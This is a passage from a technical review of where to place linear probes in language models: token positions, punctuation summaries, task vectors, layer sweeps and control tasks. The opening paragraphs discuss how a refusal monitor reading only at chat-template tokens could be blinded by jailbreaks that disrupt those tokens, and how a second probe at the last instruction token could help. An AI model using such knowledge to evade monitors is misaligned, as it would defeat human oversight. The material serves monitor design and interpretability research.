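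Zhao and colleagues offer their template-removal results as support for this account. If it is right, the turn boundary is a natural place to predict a refusal, but a monitor that reads only there may be vulnerable to some jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works by disrupting the information collected at the template tokens may change the probe's reading along with the model's behaviour. The monitor could then miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse. A second probe at the last instruction token could help, because the vector there doesn't depend on the template tokens that follow.

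Leong and colleagues found that detaching the safety mechanism from the template is a promising way to make models less vulnerable. If developers trained models this way, the best position for a refusal probe could move, so a position chosen for one version of a model might not suit the next.

### Inserting the template tokens again

Since template tokens collect information from the text before them, a researcher can insert more of them wherever a reading would be useful. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted replies partway through, inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and read the activations at those tokens. For comparison, they also read the activations at the last token the model had generated.

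They trained logistic probes on 30,000 conversations, 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful. They took a reading every 25 tokens in the first 500 tokens of each reply, which gave 600,000 training examples. Probes at the inserted tokens classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly, across several families of models. Probes at the last generated token did substantially worse. Both sets of probes used the same conversations, so the difference must come from the choice of token.

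In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues also varied what they inserted. The role marker often gave the clearest reading, and sometimes beat the last token of the full turn-opening sequence. A line break alone did much worse than any of the special tokens.

This is consistent with the results for Gemma, where the final prompt token is a line break and works about as well as the role marker. A token's position in the template seems to matter more than its text. Gemma's line break comes directly after the role marker and can carry information from it, while a line break inserted by itself in the middle of a reply is ordinary formatting and doesn't signal that a new turn is about to begin.

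The high accuracy was measured on readings taken throughout the replies, so it may not hold for a reading taken before the reply. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, harmful and benign conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt. They became easier to separate at the inserted role marker as the reply grew longer, presumably because the reply contained more harmful text. Such a map can hide differences that a probe on the full vector would find, so this overlap doesn't prove that an early reading would fail.

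### The token just before the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues present Claude's prompt format as ending with the word "Assistant" and a colon, so the colon is the final prompt token. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as an angry complaint calling for a calm answer. They read their emotion probes at a full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon. The two sets of readings had a correlation of only 0.11.

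They then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the probe readings over those tokens. The readings at the colon predicted the emotion in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 at the full stop. In all eight cases the reading for "loving" rose between the full stop and the colon, which is consistent with the model preparing a caring answer whatever the user's mood.

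Eight prompts is a very small sample. All eight messages also end with the question "What do you think?", so the full stop comes a few tokens before the end of the user's text, and the comparison isn't quite between the last instruction token and the final prompt token. A reading at the question mark might have predicted the reply better.

Another example shows how much of the prompt's meaning can reach the colon. In two messages that differ by only one digit, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, feeling great, and wanting more. The larger dose is dangerous. In the later layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for that dose, and the difference peaked sharply at the end of the prompt, where the assistant's reply begins. Since the user is cheerful in both messages, the reading reflects the situation and not the user's stated feelings.

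Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a similar result for character traits. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The researchers wrote system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) that encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees. The persona vector's activation before the reply predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. According to the summary *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy*, the researchers measured this activation at a selected layer after the last prompt token.

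The prompt provides an easy explanation for this finding. A system prompt that tells a model to be evil makes an evil reply more likely, and a person who read it could often have predicted the result. The finding supports probing the final prompt token to forecast the reply's character, but it is weaker evidence that the model has made an assessment that couldn't be inferred from the prompt's text.

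The coming reply's refusal, emotional tone and character traits are all readable at the final prompt token, as expected, since the vector there determines the reply's first word. A low score for a task at this token may mean that the model rates the task poorly, or only that the reply will begin with an apology.

### Adding an unfinished sentence

Sometimes none of the existing tokens gives a clear reading. For example, remarks throughout a conversation may reveal a user's age, but answering a question about dinosaurs may not require the model to combine that information at any one token. A researcher can then add an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its last word.

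The next word should be an age, so the model has to gather the evidence about age to predict it. The added sentence creates a position like the final prompt token, except that the vector there has to determine an answer to the researcher's question instead of the start of a reply.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes one use for such readings, a prototype interface that shows users how a chatbot represents them, including on sensitive attributes, and lets them correct that representation. The design uses separate probes to read these representations and to control them. A reading probe can use a position the researcher creates by adding a sentence, but a control probe has to work on activations that influence an ordinary reply, and ordinary conversations don't contain that sentence.

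Adding a sentence like this can change what the probe measures. A successful reading after "I think the age of this user is" shows that the model can infer the user's age when the text calls for it. It does not show that the age would have affected the reply, and without the sentence the model may never have inferred it. Similarly, a sentence about the task, such as "The chance that I will solve this problem is", may prompt an estimate that the model would not otherwise have made.

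The sentence's wording and placement also matter. "I" refers to the assistant if the sentence comes after the role marker, but if it comes before the end-of-turn token, the user appears to be guessing their own age. The sentence also presupposes an answer, and the model will produce some age even if the conversation contains no clue. If the labels come from conversations with obvious clues, the reading could look more reliable than it is.

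The added sentence doesn't change the vectors at the original prompt's tokens, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A researcher can therefore run the extended prompt once and train one probe at the final token of the original prompt and another at the end of the added sentence. If both probes do well, the information was already present at the end of the original prompt. If only the second does well, the model may have gathered the information in response to the added sentence.

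The model's probabilities for the next word are also worth checking. If they predict the user's age as well as the probe does, the probe adds nothing beyond what asking the model would reveal. To keep the sentence out of the reply, the software can process it in a temporary branch, take the reading, and then continue from the original prompt's stored keys and values. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of branch for their inserted tokens.

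### A rule for choosing

The choice of which token to probe first should depend on the label. If the label describes the request, as harmfulness does, the last instruction token is the place to start. If it describes the coming reply, such as its tone or whether it will be a refusal, the place to start is the final prompt token, and the role marker is also worth trying. For preference labels, any of the three turn-boundary tokens is a reasonable start, but the last instruction token should be compared with them. Adding a sentence to the prompt is best reserved for information that none of these positions provides, and the results should be compared with a reading from the ordinary prompt.

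The next step is to compare the candidates on validation data that includes cases where the model's reply isn't the one the request would normally get. For a harmfulness probe, these are harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts. Even a few dozen of them can reveal a difference that wouldn't show up in thousands of ordinary prompts. Resampling the validation prompts with replacement a thousand times, and recalculating both scores each time, helps show whether a small advantage is real. If the better position keeps changing, it makes sense to treat the two as tied.

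When tokens perform equally well, the end-of-turn token has a practical advantage. In many templates it also closes the assistant's turn, so the same probe can score a finished reply. Gilg and colleagues used a probe on this token to score true and false statements placed in either the user's turn or the assistant's. In Gemma, the average scores for true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart, although they had trained the probe only on users' tasks.

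## Summaries at punctuation and label words earlier in the prompt

Language models also gather information at tokens well before the end of the prompt. Researchers described this in 2023 in models that continue a text without a chat template, and so have no turn boundary to probe. In "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the model can store John's dislike at the comma, which has no emotional meaning of its own, and use it several sentences later.

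### Sentiment at commas

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of early open models. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive words from negative ones, then traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention, carried sentiment directly from "horrible" and "hated" to the end of the prompt. Others wrote it to the second "movie", and later heads read it there. The researchers named this pattern the summarization motif.

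The model may never use the sentiment that a probe detects at a neutral word, so a probe can't establish the pattern. To separate the stored summary from the emotional words, Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B short stories about two people who feel differently about parties. Each story ends with an invitation to a gala and the words "John feels very". They measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". They then copied attention values from a story with the opposite feelings into the original run, either at the emotional phrase, at the comma after it, or at both. They kept the attention weights fixed so the model couldn't stop attending to the altered tokens.

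| Values replaced | Change in the score gap |
|---|---|
| Phrase and comma | −75% |
| Phrase only | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The comma matters as much as the whole phrase before it, and punctuation seems to matter more as distance grows. The researchers also tested full stops in place of commas. Altering the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of altering the phrases when nothing separated the phrases from the rest of the story, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. This increase is a reason to expect summaries in long prompts, although 22 tokens is still a short distance.

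The researchers then used real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, compared with 50% for chance.

| Alteration | Accuracy | Drop in the score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random directions at every token | above 99% | under 1% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 71% |
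| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Replace each comma's vector with the average comma vector | 81% | 17% |

Removing sentiment everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 points, and removing it only at commas lowers accuracy by 18, nearly half as much. The score gap shrinks by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second, about a quarter as much. Both comparisons support the idea that the model stores a summary at commas, but the accuracy figures depend on how many reviews happened to lie near the boundary between positive and negative. The experiment also didn't compare commas with other neutral words, so it doesn't show that commas are special.

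*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a single direction may miss part of how models represent sentiment. The missing part seems to matter little at the commas for classifying reviews, because replacing the whole vector there lowered accuracy by only one point more than removing the single direction.

### Truth at the end of a statement

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a similar pattern for facts in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Their prompt contains two statements, each correctly labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third without a label: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They copied one vector at a time from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE.

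Changing the vectors had a clear effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement ("Canada" and the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so any difference between their vectors comes from the city's name earlier in the prompt. Changing these vectors still shifts the model's answer, even though the word "Chicago" and its own vectors stay the same.

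The copied vectors might contain the statement's truth, or just a copy of the city's name. To test this, Marks and Tegmark computed a difference-of-means direction from true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. They added or subtracted it at the end of statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answers to false statements 85% of the way to the average for true ones, and the answers to true statements 97% of the way to the average for false ones. A copied city name can't explain this effect, because the statements it changed were about vocabulary.

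Plausibility is harder to rule out. A direction that separates likely from unlikely endings in nonfactual text moved the answers 70% and 54% of the way. True statements about vocabulary are also much more probable as text than false ones, so some of the apparent truth signal may be plausibility. But probes trained on the likely and unlikely endings did worse than chance on some sets of statements where truth and probability diverge, so plausibility is probably not the whole explanation.

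The researchers altered the statement's last word and the punctuation together, so we don't know how much the punctuation contributed on its own. The punctuation still has an advantage for probing, because the largest differences between vectors at the last word sometimes reflected which country the statement named, regardless of whether the statement was true.

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models gathered information at the closing punctuation in prompts about both cities and vocabulary, but the 70-billion-parameter model did so only for cities. A position that works for one kind of prompt may therefore fail for another in the same model.

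### Label words in prompts that teach by example

A prompt can teach a task by showing solved examples, which researchers call in-context learning. For instance, it may contain several film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment: Positive" or "Sentiment: Negative", and end with an unlabelled review and "Sentiment:". In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that in early layers, label words such as "Positive" collect information from the examples, and that the final token draws on these label words in later layers.

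They tested this on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) using four classification tasks. When they blocked label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, the models' answers changed considerably. Blocking label words in the last five layers had little effect, as did blocking randomly chosen other words. The pattern doesn't seem to depend on the label's meaning, since they got similar results in LLaMA-33B with the labels "A" and "B".

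But a label word could help simply by showing which answers are possible. To separate this effect from that of stored information, Wang and colleagues removed the examples and kept only the vectors the model had computed at the label words and formatting words such as "Review:". For comparison, they kept the same words as plain text, so the model computed their vectors without the examples. The table gives the results for GPT-J, averaged over the four tasks.

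| What remains of the examples | Accuracy | Same answer as with full examples |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56.8% | 100% |
| Stored vectors of label and formatting words | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| Text of label and formatting words | 40.8% | 53.5% |
| Stored vectors of formatting words and random other words | 31.5% | 49.0% |
| The same, with the best of 20 random choices | 52.3% | 71.1% |

The stored vectors did almost 15 points better than the same words given as text, so they must contain information from the examples. The best random choice came within about three points of them, which suggests that other words hold much of this information too. The label vectors didn't work without the formatting words. Accuracy was modest even with the full examples, so the last column is a better measure of how much of the original computation is preserved.

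### A whole task in one vector

Label words are spread through the prompt, but the model has to bring their information together before it answers. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that a single vector at the last token can hold most of what the examples teach. Suppose the task is to name a country's capital:

1. Give the model the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, Egypt →" and record the vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. Egypt is only a placeholder.
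2. Start a new run with the prompt "France →", which has no examples.
3. At the same layer, replace the arrow's vector with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the next word is "Paris".

The new prompt contains no examples, so the instruction to name a capital must come from the recorded vector. The examples used to produce that vector don't mention France, so "Paris" can't have come from them. The replacement also deletes any information about France stored at the arrow, so the later layers must get the country from its own token and apply the rule to it.

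In LLaMA 13B, accuracy on capitals was 17% without examples, 84% with the recorded vector and 86% with ordinary examples. Over 18 tasks and several models, accuracy with the vector was about 80% to 90% of accuracy with ordinary examples. Some tasks lost more, such as French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, where accuracy was 54% with the vector and 72% with examples.

Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on this vector when it can still see the examples. They showed a model examples of picking the last item in a list, then inserted a vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time. The later layers therefore seem to take the rule mainly from the vector, even when the examples in the prompt contradict it.

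In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the rule. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average output from correct examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The most effective heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, which fits the findings on label words. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector for the task.

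Across six tasks, adding the function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. Adding the average of the entire last-token vector raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%, probably because that average contains much information besides the task.

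The vector also works in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but adding the country-capital vector makes it continue with Amsterdam. The vector does more than raise the probability of capital cities in general. Todd and colleagues built another vector that favours the same words as the original, and it produced the correct capital 29.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the original.

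A vector like this summarizes the prompt's content, because it specifies which operation to perform, but it doesn't have to include any assessment of the task.

Hendel and colleagues studied simple tasks with one-token answers, so a request that needs several steps may not fit into one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says the mechanism is poorly understood and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the preceding examples. It also cites evidence that combining the vectors at several arrows improves the result, which weakens the idea that the last arrow holds all the information about the task.

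### Why training would produce stored information

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token at every position would store information that is useful later. The first, called pre-caching, is that the model computes something at one token because later tokens will need it, even if it has no use at that token. The second, called breadcrumbs, is that the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

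Training allows pre-caching because it minimizes the sum of the prediction errors at all positions. Attention lets a later prediction depend on earlier vectors, so training adjusts the computation at an early token to reduce later errors as well as its own. Wu and colleagues removed the influence of later errors on earlier computation, a method they call myopic training. If a model trained this way performs much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary model must have benefited from pre-caching.

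The first experiment used a task where preparing in advance helps. A two-layer model reads a series of random numbers, and at each position the right output is usually the current number, *x*. Occasionally it is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers. Such a small model has trouble computing ten sines at once, so it does better by computing one at each position in advance. In one version the sum was the right output only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines would never be needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The ordinary model still reached an error of 0.096, while the myopic model's error was 1.10, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Linear probes found the sine at each position in the ordinary model, and a linear probe could not have computed it from the input alone.

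On ordinary language, by contrast, myopic training reduced the performance of small models like GPT-2 only slightly, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, the model in which Tigges and colleagues studied commas. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before each output carried information mainly about the next few tokens in a grammar task, but about tokens further ahead in a path-finding task.

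Breadcrumbs could explain the summary at the comma after "John hates parties", because John's dislike immediately helps to predict "and avoids them". They explain summaries at label words less naturally. After "Positive", the prompt moves on to the next "Review:" whatever the last review contained, so details of that review have little immediate use. Preference also has little immediate use at Gemma's end-of-turn token, because a line break always follows. Pre-caching is a plausible explanation in both cases. Another is that a model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at commas may also run at tokens where it has no immediate use. Wu and colleagues compared whole models, so their results don't show which explanation holds for a particular token.

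### Punctuation as context memory

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, looked beyond sentiment and truth and measured how much of the preceding text they could reconstruct from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reproduce the text before the token. On Wikipedia passages, determiners such as "the" and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. This held for models of various sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

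The result supports the claim that neutral tokens hold a lot of context, and extends it to newer models and general text. It is weaker evidence about whether the model uses that context, because the trained copy is far more powerful than a linear probe and may recover information that no later layer would.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted tokens from the prompts of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Removing punctuation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. One would expect this larger loss on long texts if punctuation stores context for later use.

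But deleting a comma removes its grammatical role as well as anything stored there, and it leaves the model with unusual text. The researchers partly addressed this by asking GPT-4o to remove only words and punctuation that didn't affect the meaning. Accuracy still fell on both tests, but the text was still unusual, which alone could have lowered accuracy. Tigges and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence that the model uses what is stored at punctuation, because they changed only the activations and not the text.

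The finding about determiners complicates the idea that the model summarizes a clause at its end. "The" usually comes at the start of a phrase, when there is nothing new to sum up. But almost any noun can follow it, so the model needs a lot of context to predict the next word, and the breadcrumbs hypothesis would explain why probes can read so much there. The same effect may help a probe do well at a comma. Comparing that probe with one at a nearby "the" would help show whether the comma holds a summary of its clause or just a large share of the general context.

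## Choosing a layer

Each token has a separate vector after every layer, so Gemma-3-27B gives 62 possible readings per token. Researchers usually choose between them with a layer sweep, in which they train the same kind of probe at many layers, score each one on tasks outside its training set, and plot the score against depth. A sweep takes little compute because a single prefill per task produces the vectors for every layer. For 6,000 tasks, the vectors of one token per task at all 62 layers take up about 4 gigabytes.

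### Reading the curve

Gilg and colleagues probed 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, about every third layer from 2 to 59. The correlation between predicted and fitted utility was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, then declined slowly. It peaked at 0.835 for the role marker, at layer 29, and at 0.825 for the end-of-turn token, at layer 32.

Layers 29 and 32 are adjacent in this sweep, so the different peaks don't show that probing the two tokens requires different layers. The plateau covers only four of the measured layers.

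Scores from the sweep can be compared with each other but not with the paper's headline accuracy, which comes from a separate evaluation. The end-of-turn probe at layer 32 scores 0.825 in the sweep and about 0.867 in the headline evaluation. Comparing one layer's sweep score with another layer's headline score could therefore make the worse layer look better.

### What the early layers already predict

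The score at layer 2 is at least as informative as the peak score. The end-of-turn token is the same in every prompt, so the vector that enters the network there contains nothing about the task. By layer 2, only two or three rounds of attention could have added information from the prompt, so the vector probably reflects little more than which words occur in it.

The words in a task can predict much of Gemma's preferences. Its lowest-ranked tasks include requests about bribing employees and making false health claims, while its highest-ranked include writing a story. A probe that only detected words like "bribe" and "story" would put many tasks in roughly the right order without measuring any evaluation by the model.

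The early layers can therefore serve as a content baseline. Squaring a probe's correlation gives the share of the variation in utility that it accounts for, which is 36% at layer 2 and 68% at layer 32. If the layer-32 probe captures everything the layer-2 probe does, it also explains about half of what the layer-2 probe leaves unexplained. This gain is better evidence of an assessment than the peak correlation. A rise from 0.2 to 0.7 across layers would be more interesting than a rise from 0.78 to 0.8, despite the lower peak.

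Layer 2 is an imperfect baseline because it might already contain a crude evaluation, for example if training has given the word "bribe" a negative value. Later layers also represent content better, for example that "kill the lights" is about a switch, so some of the gain over layer 2 comes from content. A probe on a separate text model's embeddings is a more demanding comparison.

A curve that is flat almost from the start is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used small neural networks as probes to predict properties of a reply from the prompt's activations. The probes for the answer's correctness did about equally well at all layers except the first few. The researchers suggest that models encode this property early, but the curve would look the same if the question's wording predicted whether the answer would be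 correct and later layers added no information.

Probing the input to the first layer can also reveal mistakes in the experiment. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports results from probing different layers for hallucination, a model's invention of false information. In one small model, Pythia-410M, the best probe was at the input, where the vector depends only on the token. A probe there can't do better than chance if that token is the same in every prompt, and if the token varies, the probe can only learn which tokens tend to precede a hallucination. The paper leaves open whether the result is an artefact of how the software extracted the activations.

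Zhao and colleagues found that requests cluster by harmfulness at the last instruction token in all layers. In the first few layers, however, the vector at that position still largely reflects the token itself, so two sets of requests could separate just because they end in different punctuation.

### Whether the layers share a direction

Two probes can have similar accuracy but very different weights. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a researcher can compare probes from different layers by the cosine similarity of their weights. Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.014 of zero, so even 0.5 is a strong resemblance.

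In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues found two groups of probes. Probes from layers 29 to 59 had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 between adjacent layers in the sweep. Probes from layers 2 to 17 formed a looser group and were nearly at right angles to the later ones. The probe directions stabilize at around layer 26. Accuracy rises smoothly through the layers where the directions change, so the accuracy curve doesn't reveal the change.

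A low cosine between two probes doesn't prove that they read different information. Suppose two numbers in the vector always have the same value. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of zero, yet they make identical predictions. Something like this may happen in Gemma. At layer 32, probes trained on different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, but a probe trained on one persona predicted another persona's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44.

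Gilg and colleagues tested transfer between layers by training a probe at one layer, applying it unchanged to the vectors from another, and measuring how well it predicted utility. Probes trained at about layer 26 or later worked nearly as well at any other layer in that range. Probes from early layers did poorly at late layers, and vice versa.

The researchers conclude that the model has a single preference axis that is stable across most of the network, though the stable part covers only a little over half of the layers. Some of that stability comes from the residual stream, which by default keeps what earlier layers added, so a probe can keep working even if no later layer uses the information. Steering has the most effect earlier in the network, with a peak at layer 23.

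Early probes may detect mostly wording, which would explain why they transfer poorly. But transfer would also be poor if the model represented the same information in a different direction at each layer, so this result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The agreement between later layers is reassuring when choosing one to probe. Gilg and colleagues repeated the tests between personas at layers 25, 32, 39, 46 and 53, and average transfer stayed at about the same level, so their conclusion doesn't depend on having chosen layer 32.

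Even if probes at different layers of a model agree, a probe trained on that model can fail on a retrained version with the same best layer. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to behave like a sadist. Probes for both versions did best at layer 38, but the correlation was −0.10 when they applied the original model's probe to the sadistic version and 0.05 the other way round.

### Are the middle layers best?

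Researchers often recommend the middle layers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models for a different assessment, whether a model will answer a trivia question correctly. It used difference-of-means probes at every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones. Probe accuracy was low in early layers and levelled off around the midpoint. The table lists the best layers from *No Answer Needed*, along with those for preference from Gilg and colleagues and those for hallucination from *Detection Without Correction*.

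| What the probe predicts | Model | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, role marker | Gemma-3-27B | 47% (layer 29 of 62) |
| Preference, end-of-turn token | Gemma-3-27B | 52% (layer 32 of 62) |
| Preference | Qwen-3.5-122B | 79% (layer 38 of 48) |
| Correct answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (layer 14 of 32) |
| Correct answer | Mistral 7B | 50% (layer 16 of 32) |
| Correct answer | Ministral 8B | 50% (layer 18 of 36) |
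| Correct answer | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 69% (layer 44 of 64) |
| Correct answer | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% (layer 22 of 28) |
| Correct answer | Llama 3.3 70B | 95% (layer 76 of 80) |
| Hallucination | Pythia-410M | 0% |
| Hallucination | GPT-2 Small | 9% |
| Hallucination | Pythia-6.9B | 25% |
| Hallucination | Pythia-160M | 45% |
| Hallucination | Pythia-1.4B | 47% |
| Hallucination | GPT-2 XL | 59% |
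| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% |

In half of the 16 entries, the best layer lies between 40% and 60% of the model's depth, so the middle is a reasonable first guess. But the exceptions are too large and frequent for this to be a general rule. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer was the last one sampled, so the true peak could be even later.

The model family seems to matter. All four entries for models built on Qwen are at 69% depth or deeper. When Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted two Qwen mathematics models' success on competition problems in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, accuracy also tended to keep rising with depth. *Detection Without Correction* links Qwen's late peak to instruction tuning. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma, Mistral and Ministral are instruction-tuned too and peak near the middle.

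The paper also says, with little support from its own numbers, that the best depth varies systematically with model size. It describes two of the seven models as anomalous and lists Pythia-160M among the small models that peak very early, although that model's best layer is at 45% depth.

The best layer also depends on the property being predicted. Dong and colleagues found that probes for the length of a reply, or the number of reasoning steps in it, did best in the middle layers. Probes for a particular choice within the reply, such as which animal a story would feature, did best in later layers of the same models.

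Even for one model and one label, the best layer can depend on the test data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied directions learnt from trivia questions to other subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction from layer 76 predicted success on simple arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.835, while the direction from layer 32 reached 0.979. For questions about which country a city is in, layer 72 was best, but layer 76 was only 0.009 behind. The city result fits the researchers' claim that one layer per model comes very close to the best layer for each dataset, but the arithmetic result does not.

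A sensible default is to start near the midpoint, expect the best layer to be there or later, and let a sweep decide.

### How to run a sweep

The first step is a coarse sweep of about a dozen evenly spaced layers, including the input and the last layer. Using the same number of layers for every model keeps comparisons fair. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of what models represent about the characters in words, initially sampled every fourth layer. This gave deeper models more chances at a high score, so the final version used twelve layers for each model.

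The ridge penalty α on the probe's weights needs tuning separately at each layer, because vectors can be much longer at some layers than at others. Doubling every number in the vectors has the same effect as dividing α by four. With one fixed α, the curve of probe performance across layers could partly reflect changes in vector length.

A fine sweep then tests every layer around the highest scores. If several neighbouring layers are nearly tied, one in the middle of the group is a safer choice than the top scorer. For example, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues selected layer 14 for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, but layer 16 scored higher on another, by 0.803 to 0.802. If the probe must work on new subjects, the sweep should also include a validation score on subjects absent from training.

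Like any other setting, the chosen layer then needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it. *Character Information in Language Models* chose the layer on two thirds of the words, scored it on the remaining third, and repeated this so that each third was used once for scoring. Taking the highest point of the accuracy curve instead overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That is small compared with Gemma's rise from 0.6 to 0.8, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two layers on the plateau.

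A separate test matters more when validation data are scarce. Lugoloobi and colleagues had only 160 validation problems for one set of competition problems. For a model with 28 layers, they compared 1,120 combinations of layer, token and penalty, using five candidate tokens and eight penalties. A correlation of 0.64 measured on 160 problems typically varies by about 0.05 from sample to sample, so the choice of layer depends partly on chance. The reported accuracy is still reliable because they tested the winning combination once, on 2,975 other problems.

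The published result should include the whole curve of scores by layer, including the score at the earliest layer, and list the layers sampled. It should also state how the layers are numbered, because the same number can refer to different vectors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call the first layer 0, whereas others use 0 for the input to the first layer.

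## Separating an assessment from the content of the prompt

Gemma-3-27B strongly prefers maths and fiction to other kinds of task and avoids harmful requests, according to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum post with early results from the project that became Gilg and colleagues' paper. A probe that recognised only the topic of a prompt could therefore predict some of these preferences. If differences between topics accounted for half of the variance in utility, that probe would reach a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

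A probe that reads the prompt's content instead of the model's assessment would also do well on new tasks from the same topics. To detect this, researchers need tests on which the two kinds of probe would score differently. The weakest of these tests only check that the probe hasn't memorised its labels, while the strongest keep the task the same and change what the model prefers.

### Control tasks

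A flexible probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the activations tell it little more than which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept it for all occurrences of that word. If "cat" happened to get the label for adverbs, every "cat" in the training and test data counted as an adverb. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

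selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task, but it is far better at memorising random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is one of the main arguments for linear probes.

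Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps the probe memorise.

Control tasks need to be adapted for preference probes. Most tasks appear only once in the data, so if each had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new tasks and every probe would look selective. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs in the data.

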